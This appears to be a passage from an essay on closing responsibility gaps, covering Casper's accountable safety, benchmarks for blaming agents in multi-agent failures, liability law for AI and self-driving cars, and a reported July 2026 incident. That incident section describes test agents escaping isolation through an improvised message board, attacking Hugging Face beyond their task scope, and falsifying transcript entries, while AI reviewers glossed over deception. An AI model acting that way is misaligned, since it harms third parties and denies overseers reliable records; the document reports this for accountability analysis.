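In *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget*, Buterin and Griffith (2017) designed a system in which a serious offence produces its own proof. The system was meant for Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers store as a chain of blocks. The chain can split into branches with different histories, which someone might exploit to spend the same coins twice. Under Casper, participants called validators deposit coins, known as their stake, and vote on which branch counts. Once they have finalised a block, users treat it as permanent. The rules prohibit validators from finalising two conflicting blocks, meaning blocks on different branches.

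Validators vote only on checkpoints, which are every hundredth block. A checkpoint's height is its place in the sequence of checkpoints. Each vote is a signed message that names a source checkpoint and a later target on the same branch. If validators with at least two-thirds of all deposits cast the same vote, it creates a link from the source to the target. A checkpoint is justified if it is the first block or if a link leads to it from a justified checkpoint. A justified checkpoint is finalised if a link leads from it to the next checkpoint on its branch.

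Validators must follow two rules. A validator must not cast two different votes whose targets have the same height, and it must not cast a vote that spans another of its votes. For example, it cannot vote from height 2 to height 5 and also from height 3 to height 4.

To see why the offenders can be identified after a disaster, suppose the deposits total 300 coins. Each link needs votes from validators with at least 200 coins, so two different links need at least 400 coins' worth of votes. Since only 300 coins are deposited, validators with at least 100 coins must have voted for both links.

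Now suppose the validators finalise checkpoint A at height 3 and checkpoint B at height 6 on another branch.

1. Links lead to A at height 3 and from A to the next checkpoint at height 4. A chain of links also leads from the first block to B.
2. If the chain to B includes a checkpoint at height 3 or 4, there are two links with targets at the same height. The validators who voted for both broke the first rule.
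3. If the chain to B skips both heights, one of its links must jump from height 2 or lower to height 5 or higher. That link spans the one from A, so the validators who voted for both broke the second rule.

If A and B have the same height, the first rule is broken immediately. In every case, validators with at least a third of the total stake broke a rule. Buterin and Griffith call this property accountable safety. The survey *SoK* (2025) gives the figure as more than a third, but two majorities of exactly two-thirds can overlap in exactly a third.

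In Casper, the signed votes are the record, the signatures link them to validators, and anyone can be the judge, since two conflicting votes from the same validator are enough to prove an offence. Whoever submits them gets a small finder's fee, and the offender loses its whole deposit. Earlier versions had four rules, but Buterin and Griffith dropped two so that a judge would not need to know the state of the chain. When two bans protect equally well, designers of other laws should also prefer the one whose violation is easier to prove.

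*Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) explains why the judge is also fair. The underlying protocol can require exactly one vote in each period, so a validator that follows it never breaks the first rule. But a signature identifies only a cryptographic key, so if a thief uses a stolen key to sign votes that break the rule, the honest owner loses the deposit.

If the owner has put down a deposit that can be taken as a penalty, nobody has to know who the owner is. *Accountability and Identifiability* gives a formal definition of accountability that covers cases like this, with anonymous parties.

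### Where Casper's guarantee fails

The proof depends on the two majorities overlapping, which they may not do if validators join and leave. If one set of validators finalises a checkpoint on one branch and an entirely different set finalises a conflicting checkpoint on another, no validator has voted twice. Buterin and Griffith prevent this by requiring two-thirds of an older set of validators and two-thirds of a newer set to support each link.

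Validators might also withdraw their deposits before signing conflicting votes. The judge could still identify the keys but would have no deposit to take. Casper therefore locks deposits for about four months after a validator leaves. It also relies on users checking the chain every month or two so that they ignore attempts to rewrite older history.

*Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (2019) describes a remaining gap. If many validators drop out, a recovery mechanism gradually reduces the deposits of those who don't vote, so that the rest can reach a two-thirds majority again. If a long network failure split the validators into two groups, this could happen in both, and each group would then finalise its own branch without any validator breaking a rule.

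The signed votes also prove only what validators did. If validators with more than a third of the total stake stop voting, the chain can't finalise anything, but a missing vote could be due to a strike, a crash or a network fault. Gap-free laws need evidence of omissions too, because an agent that is counterfactually responsible failed to do something. In the river example, every factory must dump once per cycle, so a signed record that c dumped on day 2 also proves that it didn't dump on day 1. Elsewhere, a designer can require agents to register what they chose, including a choice to do nothing.

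### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Casper's validators send a few fixed kinds of message, so the combinations that count as offences are easy to define. Groups of language-model agents are much harder to judge because they exchange free text and can fail at a task without breaking any rule.

The Who&When benchmark, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), tests whether language models can identify the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of language-model agents, with the correct answers marked by human annotators. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. This criterion is looser than Shi and Naumov's because it depends on what would have happened given how the other agents behaved.

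The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Models were better at finding the agent when given the whole log at once, but better at finding the step when they went through the log step by step. A judge like this is complete, because it always names an agent, but it is far from fair. These scores come from models that are now well over a year old, so they are only a starting point.

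Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, reports a much higher figure, 97%, from simulations. The system keeps a log that agents cannot secretly alter and monitors the group's behaviour for changes. It then estimates which agents influenced which events, partly by testing whether an agent's past behaviour helps predict what happens later. It ranks agents by their approximate Shapley shares and changes the rewards or behaviour of the highest-ranked.

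Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations of two tasks, mostly with up to 100 agents, of which up to 10% were attackers. The system took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation. When 10% of the agents were attackers, it ranked the right agent as most responsible 97% of the time.

That is a good result, but for an easier problem. Alqithami put the attackers into the simulation and assumed they could not forge log entries. The 97% also does not measure harm that agents cause while lawfully pursuing their own rewards, which is the case a gap-free law is designed for.

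Finding the culprits also reduced the harm less than the accuracy might suggest. Compared with ordinary training, the system reduced the share of compromised interactions in 96% of the settings, but the median reduction was only 11.9%, such as a fall from 50% to about 44%. Alqithami's theorem guarantees only that, if interventions penalize attackers enough relative to what they gain, this share eventually stays below some level under 100%, which could be as high as 99%.

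### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored them worked.

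The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. By matching the two, they could identify the agent that set up the board, the one that first found working login details for Hugging Face, and the one that first ran its own code on the company's servers. They also found that one coordinator had handed out about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. After tracing 100 randomly chosen messages, they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

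The transcripts also contained evidence of what the agents knew. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, but they joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

But the records had faults that would matter to a judge:

- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some agents had also communicated outside the board.
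- About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but could not rule out subtler uses.
- Agents chose their own names. The investigators at first took part of one agent's name for a phase of a project, and learned what it meant only on their third visit.

The investigators were also short of time, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of the material. These reviewers made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the AI reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found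 no sign that the reviewers lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. So even in 2026, using AI reviewers to trace a large incident produced a useful history but not proof in every case.

### What leads back to the operator

If the rule was that agents must stay within their assigned tasks, about 700 agents broke it, but probably none of them could have prevented the attack alone. Even the agent that founded the message board was replaceable, since other agents had set up a different one five hours earlier. If an agent is responsible only when it had a sure way to prevent the harm, the agents on their own leave a responsibility gap.

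OpenAI had more control. It ran the agents on a shared service that didn't separate their activity. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not assess this. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they followed one another's instructions.

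The agents' transcripts can't show who at OpenAI made these decisions or what those people knew. The agreement between METR and OpenAI also excluded questions about how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether specific training runs reinforced such behaviour. Such a full investigation could take weeks or months.

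Like Graf and colleagues' mandated judge, METR depended on evidence from the parties. OpenAI set the period under investigation, supplied the data, and could remove non-public information from the report. It first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later added a much broader set to address gaps METR had pointed out. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But it also says that some of its decisions about the report were affected by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about discouraging companies.

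About 95% of the agents in the attack could not give an account of their conduct either. They were copies of a single research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and METR could not question. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes accountability as a process in which an agent gives an account of its conduct, others question it, and they then reach a judgment. The questioning lets the agent point out circumstances beyond its control. The paper suggests that an agent that may have to give an account should decide beforehand what information to preserve. After this incident, it would be safer to keep those records where the agent cannot alter them.

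Knowing which agent did what is still useful for understanding the attack and preventing another. But such an agent exists only while it runs and owns nothing, so a verdict against it can't compensate Hugging Face. Compensation would have to come from a person or company that the law makes liable for what the agents did.

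## Laws that name someone liable for every harm

The law has long had ways to make someone pay for harm, even when nobody could have prevented it alone. A person or company is liable if the law requires them to pay compensation or a penalty. This is different from having been able to prevent the harm. An insurer may have to pay for a crash it couldn't have stopped. A passer-by who could easily have closed a sluice gate and saved the fish usually owes nothing, because English and American law impose no general duty to rescue.

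A legal rule can therefore ensure that someone always pays for a harm without ensuring that anyone could have prevented it. Existing rules differ in how close they come to ensuring both.

### Older ways of finding someone to pay

Liability usually starts with negligence, under which people pay for harm they cause by being careless. In its analysis of an AI bill, the California Legislature (2025) describes the state's negligence rule as making everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". This leaves a gap when everyone was careful, because no one is liable. Under L4, the law with no bans, each factory might have chosen its day carefully and still helped to kill the fish.

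Strict liability fills some of these gaps by making someone pay for harm whether or not they were careless. In the English case of Rylands v Fletcher (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water broke through old shafts into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had brought something dangerous onto his land and it had escaped. He could have prevented the flood for certain by not having a reservoir. Strict liability often falls on someone whose only sure way to avoid causing harm is to give up the activity.

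Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. This rule doesn't transfer easily to AI agents, because an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and an AI system, which is not a legal person, can't commit one.

When several parties are liable for the same harm, joint and several liability lets the victim claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose companies A and B are both liable for £90,000 of damage to a fish farm, and A is bankrupt. The farmer can claim the full £90,000 from B, which can then try to recover a share from A. The rule protects the farmer from A's bankruptcy, but only if the law already makes someone liable.

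The old doctrine of last clear chance comes closest to the idea of a principal agent, an agent with a safe action. In Davies v Mann (1842), a man tied his donkey's front feet together and left it on a public road, where a wagon ran it over. At the time, the owner's carelessness would normally have barred him from any compensation, but he won because the wagon driver could have avoided the donkey by driving with ordinary care.

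Shi and Naumov's definitions could give the opposite result. If the only ban in force was on leaving animals in the road, only the donkey's owner would be responsible, because he broke the law. His offence would excuse the driver, just as factory a's offence excused the sluice keeper. The court's approach seems better here, since the driver could see the donkey and still had time to stop.

The two ideas also differ in timing. The wagon driver only had to be able to avoid the donkey in front of him, whereas a safe action has to work whatever the others lawfully do. A principal agent can therefore know before anybody acts that it has a safe action, while the person with the last clear chance may find out only seconds before the harm. Last clear chance also put the whole loss on one party, but courts in Britain and most American states now usually divide damages according to fault.

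### Paying for the fish without being able to save them

If the government bans nothing on the river but makes factory c pay whenever the fish die, somebody is always liable and every factory can still dump on any day. But no day is safe for c, because if the other two factories choose at random, the fish die 1 time in 9 whatever c does.

The rule does give c a reason to look for a way to avoid paying. If restocking the river costs 900 units, c can expect to pay an average of 100 units per cycle. It would therefore gain by paying factory a less than 100 units to sign a contract not to dump on day 1, which is in effect the ban that L3 imposes. Factory c could then dump on day 1 itself, and the fish would live as long as a kept its promise.

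So liability can lead an agent to create a safe action it didn't have before. But this only works if the factories can make an enforceable contract and c has enough money to lose. If c would go bankrupt after paying 90 units, its expected loss is only 10 units per cycle, and it won't offer more than that to a. A designer who relies on liability alone should check that the liable party can afford to pay, or require it to have insurance.

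### The European chain of liable parties

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products comes close to naming someone liable for every harm within its scope. It covers software as well as physical goods, so it can apply to AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. In the preamble, the European Union calls liability without fault "the sole means of adequately addressing the problem" of sharing risks fairly. Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

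Several parties can be liable:

| Who | When they are liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the product | If the product is defective and causes damage |
| Manufacturer of a component | If the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer installed it or agreed to it |
| Anyone who substantially modifies the product | If they do so outside the manufacturer's control and then supply it |
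| Importer and authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider, such as a firm that stores and dispatches goods | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
| Distributor | If the victim can't identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |
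| Online platform | In the same situation as a distributor, if it gave consumers the impression that it was the seller |

The manufacturer could usually have prevented the harm, if only by not selling the product, and an importer could have refused to import it. A distributor, by contrast, may have to pay because it didn't tell the victim who supplied the product. It can avoid paying by keeping good records and answering within a month, but by then the injury has already happened. This resembles higher-order responsibility, since the distributor pays for leaving the victim with nobody to claim from.

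If several parties are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can try to recover money from the others. But a manufacturer that builds a small software company's software into its product may agree by contract not to recover anything from that company. The manufacturer then bears the loss, even if only the software company could have found the defect.

An outsider's wrongdoing doesn't reduce what a liable company owes the victim. If a hacker exploits a flaw in a robot lawnmower and someone loses a toe as a result, the manufacturer is liable for the full damage. This rule is sensible, and it avoids the problem in Shi and Naumov's definitions that one agent's offence can excuse everyone who obeyed the law.

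### Where the chain ends

Article 8(5) of the Directive deals with victims who get nothing because nobody in the chain is liable, or because the liable parties are insolvent or no longer exist. Member states may use schemes to compensate these victims, preferably without public money, but they don't have to. EUbusiness therefore overstates the new rules when it says that victims can always seek compensation from some business in the EU.

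A victim could reach the end of the chain if, for example, someone orders a heater by post directly from a manufacturer outside the EU. There may then be no importer, representative or distributor in the EU, and postal companies don't count as fulfilment service providers. The foreign manufacturer is still liable, but the victim may struggle to get compensation from it.

A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover throughout the time it controlled the product. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances, so the same accident could leave a gap in one country but not in another. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. This is like the yellow-light case, where forbidding Naumov's uncle to drive on would have left him no lawful way to avoid the crash.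 If anyone is to blame for a defect that the law required, it is probably whoever wrote the law, but they are not in the chain.

The right to compensation normally ends 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software if nobody developed or supplied it commercially.

The Directive also excludes some harms. Only people can claim compensation, not companies, and they can't claim for property they use exclusively for work. Hugging Face therefore couldn't use it to recover its losses from the July attack. The Directive also wouldn't cover the deaths of wild fish, unless they caused some other loss for which a person can claim.

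The Directive partly closes the gap that Matthias described, where a machine learns something dangerous after it leaves the factory. A court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect is in software they still control. A manufacturer that can update a learning machine therefore can't avoid liability just by proving that the machine learned the dangerous behaviour later. The manufacturer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

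The Directive as first published left a one-day gap. It applied to products that went on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules continued for those that went on the market before that date, so neither covered products that went on the market on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December".

### California removes an excuse

California's AB 316 is much narrower. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which applies to lawsuits against people or companies that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm. Defendants may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

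The rule doesn't restrict what companies can do with AI or make any particular party liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. They can also present evidence that someone else was at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

In Matthias's Mars vehicle example, the programmer could blame the accident on what the vehicle had learned on Mars. A Californian court would no longer accept that defence if it amounted to saying that the vehicle acted autonomously. The programmer could still argue that the algorithm was sound, to show that they had taken ordinary care.

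Gaps remain when systems cause harm in combination. Suppose two companies run trading agents that are safe on their own, but the agents react to each other unexpectedly and wipe out a customer's savings. Neither company can blame its agent's autonomy, but each can argue that it took ordinary care and could not have foreseen how the other's agent would behave. If the customer has to prove negligence and the court accepts both arguments, neither company has to compensate the customer.

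In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), Krell, who introduced the bill, says it "will help ensure there is accountability" when AI causes harm. "Help" is accurate, because the law removes one bad excuse for avoiding liability, but a victim still needs some other reason for the defendant to pay.

### Britain makes a company answer for the driving

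The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a company responsible for each authorised self-driving vehicle before anything goes wrong. Each self-driving vehicle or type of vehicle needs government authorisation, and each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. This entity must have a good reputation and sound finances, and a public register will record who it is. Its general responsibility is to ensure that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally.

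A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if, while driving itself, it does something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were in control. The government can then order the company to prevent similar infractions, compensate road users or pay a penalty. It can also suspend the vehicle's authorisation. It doesn't have to show that the company was careless.

Some vehicles will travel with nobody ready to take over. For these, the government can license an operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. If an infraction was wholly due to the operator breaking the requirements placed on it, the government can penalise the operator but not the self-driving entity. If both contributed, the self-driving entity remains answerable. The exception therefore always leaves a company that the government can penalise.

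The self-driving entity could usually have prevented the infraction by improving the vehicle or keeping it off the road. A person in the driver's seat often could not have, because the Act allows them to stop watching the road. The UK Parliament therefore gave this person, the "user-in-charge", immunity from offences that arise from how the vehicle drives itself.

The user can lose this immunity and become liable for the vehicle's driving if the vehicle signals them to take over and a set period passes. But the period must be long enough for them to get ready and take control, and the vehicle must handle the situation safely if they don't. If it fails to do so, the user keeps their immunity for any resulting offence. This is a good safeguard against making the user a moral crumple zone, although it depends on the government setting a realistic period.

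Companies also have to tell the truth about safety. If a company hides information that would have revealed a higher risk of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident then kills or seriously injures someone, an individual who committed the offence can go to prison for up to 14 years. The government can require a company to nominate a person to be responsible for its information. If the company commits certain information offences, that person is guilty too unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions.

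The system leaves some harms without a penalty. The government "may" act after an infraction but doesn't have to, and a vehicle can hurt someone without committing one. The UK government's consultation on the safety standard, *Automated vehicles* (2026), calls it unrealistic to expect no collisions and proposes that vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A vehicle that meets this standard could still hit a child who runs out from behind a van, and there might be no infraction and nobody who did anything wrong.

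Compensation comes from an older law, the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If an insured vehicle on the government's list causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for the damage, so the victim doesn't have to work out who was at fault before being paid. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains in *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018).

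Under the Act's part on *Automated vehicles*, in force since April 2021, the owner of an uninsured vehicle is liable only if the vehicle was exempt from compulsory insurance, as some public bodies' vehicles are. An owner who illegally fails to buy insurance is not liable under this section, though they may be under other laws. HSF Kramer also writes that the owner must pay if the vehicle is uninsured, which is broader than what the Act provides.

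Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in operation. The rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force in May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026). But the government can't authorise any self-driving vehicle until Parliament approves the safety principles, which is scheduled for 2027 (UK government, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). As of October 2026, Britain therefore has no authorised self-driving entities. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

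### Driving rules that assign blame

The British Act makes a company responsible for how a vehicle drives but leaves the details of safe driving to other rules. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has proposed one such set of rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) because they thought road testing alone could not prove a car safe. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and wanted self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Checking this at an average of 30 miles per hour would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever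 they changed the software.

They also accepted that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others can't escape if one swerves into it. So RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

One of its rules sets the minimum distance behind another car. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

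distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed. The rear car takes time ρ to respond and might accelerate at up to a during that time. It can then brake at a rate of at least b, while the front car can brake at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is 0.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and can then brake at 5 m/s² or more. The front car can brake at up to 8 m/s².

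1. In the half-second before it brakes, the rear car travels up to 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
2. It then needs up to 44.1 metres to stop.
3. The front car needs at least 25 metres to stop.
4. The rear car must therefore keep at least 10.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres away.

If rain reduces the rear car's reliable braking to 3 m/s², the distance doubles to 58.75 metres.

The rule makes the rear driver responsible for leaving enough space. In the yellow-light case, the lorry driver would probably have broken this rule before Naumov's uncle braked. That seems fairer than making only the uncle responsible.

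RSS also changes what counts as lawful in an emergency. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, when an object suddenly appears in front of a car, the car must steer into the next lane if that would avoid a crash without causing another, even if this breaks the rules on lane markings. The same principle, applied to traffic lights, would have let the uncle drive on. It also resembles last clear chance, because it requires a driver to avoid a crash that somebody else's mistake made likely.

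### Is RSS a useful law or only a gap-free one?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to prove that there will be no accidents if everyone follows RSS, which they call "utopia". *Vision Zero* (2019) repeats the claim that RSS mathematically guarantees safety when everyone complies. If so, RSS is a useful law, and every crash involves someone who broke it.

Part of this claim has formal support. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a proof-checking program to show that cars obeying a model of RSS don't collide in the direction of travel. This guarantee holds only if the car starts from a safe position, as *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) states. If another driver cuts in and leaves too little space, the car behind must respond properly, but it may not be able to avoid a crash. Under RSS, the driver who cut in would then be responsible.

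But Koopman and colleagues found a mistake in the distance formula. It compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens while they are still moving. Suppose both cars again travel at 20 metres per second, but the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s². The rear car would need about 12 metres less to stop than the front car, so the formula gives a minimum distance of 0. But the front car starts braking first, and the gap shrinks by almost 1.9 metres before the rear car has slowed to the same speed. If the rear car started only 1 metre behind, it hits the front car even though both drivers obeyed the formula.

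Under Shi and Naumov's definitions, a law based only on this formula is therefore not useful, but it could still be gap-free. The rear driver had a safe action, staying further back, and so is counterfactually responsible for the crash. This is harsh on a driver who trusted the formula. If responsibility also requires the driver to have known which distance was safe, nobody may be responsible. Koopman and colleagues offer a corrected formula that removes the problem in this case.

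Even a correct formula gives the wrong distance if its numbers are wrong. Brakes wear out and overheat, roads can be icy or steep, and a car has less grip for braking while it turns. The owner of the car in front may also have fitted better brakes than the designer of the rule allowed for. Using the worst value for everything would make the rule safer but could require such large distances that, as Koopman and colleagues note, nobody would want to use the car. They suggest dividing driving conditions into many small categories, each with its own limits. This allows shorter distances on a flat, dry road, but the car may select the wrong category.

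Pedestrians create another difficulty. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) tested a subset of the RSS rules in simulations. In one, a pedestrian and the front corner of a car collide, even though the behaviour being checked was proper under those rules at every step. If neither side broke a rule, that subset is not a useful law. The subset might be gap-free, because the pedestrian could have stayed on the pavement, but a rule that closes its gaps by blaming people for crossing the road would be bad.

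Some accidents are outside the model. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes a proof for two cars in a single lane that assumes no comet hits them. If one did, the car would not be responsible under RSS. This gap is not worth closing, because nobody could have prevented such a crash.

RSS is thus a useful law only in a simplified world where its measurements are right and suitable rules apply to everyone on the road. In real traffic, obeying it should make crashes less likely, and people can often use it to judge reasonably who is to blame. But a hidden patch of ice can cause a crash even when everyone followed the rules as well as they could and nobody could have known which action was safe.

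### Rules for AI agents

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, published by OpenAI in December 2023) argues that at least one human party should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an AI agent causes. This is close to a gap-free rule for AI agents, under which only people and companies can be held responsible.

The principle covers only direct harm, so it might not apply when an agent's actions do damage through a long series of other people's decisions. It also doesn't settle which party should be accountable. The company that trained the model, the company that built a product with it and the user who gave the instructions may each have had some control. If the law doesn't specify beforehand which of them is accountable, each can expect another to take precautions.

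Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its government published in January 2026, gives more practical advice. Organisations should limit what an agent can do and which data and tools it can reach, divide responsibilities clearly among the people involved, and require human approval at important points. These measures can create safe actions. If an agent can't delete a customer's records without a manager's approval, a manager who has time to check the request can prevent the deletion by refusing. But the framework is voluntary, so ignoring it doesn't by itself break the law or make an organisation liable for compensation.

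Most binding rules on liability for AI agents still come from more general laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive will cover agents as software, and AB 316 already covers them because its definition of AI includes systems with any level of autonomy.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much these general laws leave out. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that its agents had acted autonomously. But Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI had failed to take ordinary care, and OpenAI could reply that it could not have foreseen the attack. If the court agreed, Hugging Face would bear its own losses, even though OpenAI had switched off filters that METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Nobody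 would then be liable for a direct harm, the result OpenAI's own 2023 principle was meant to rule out.
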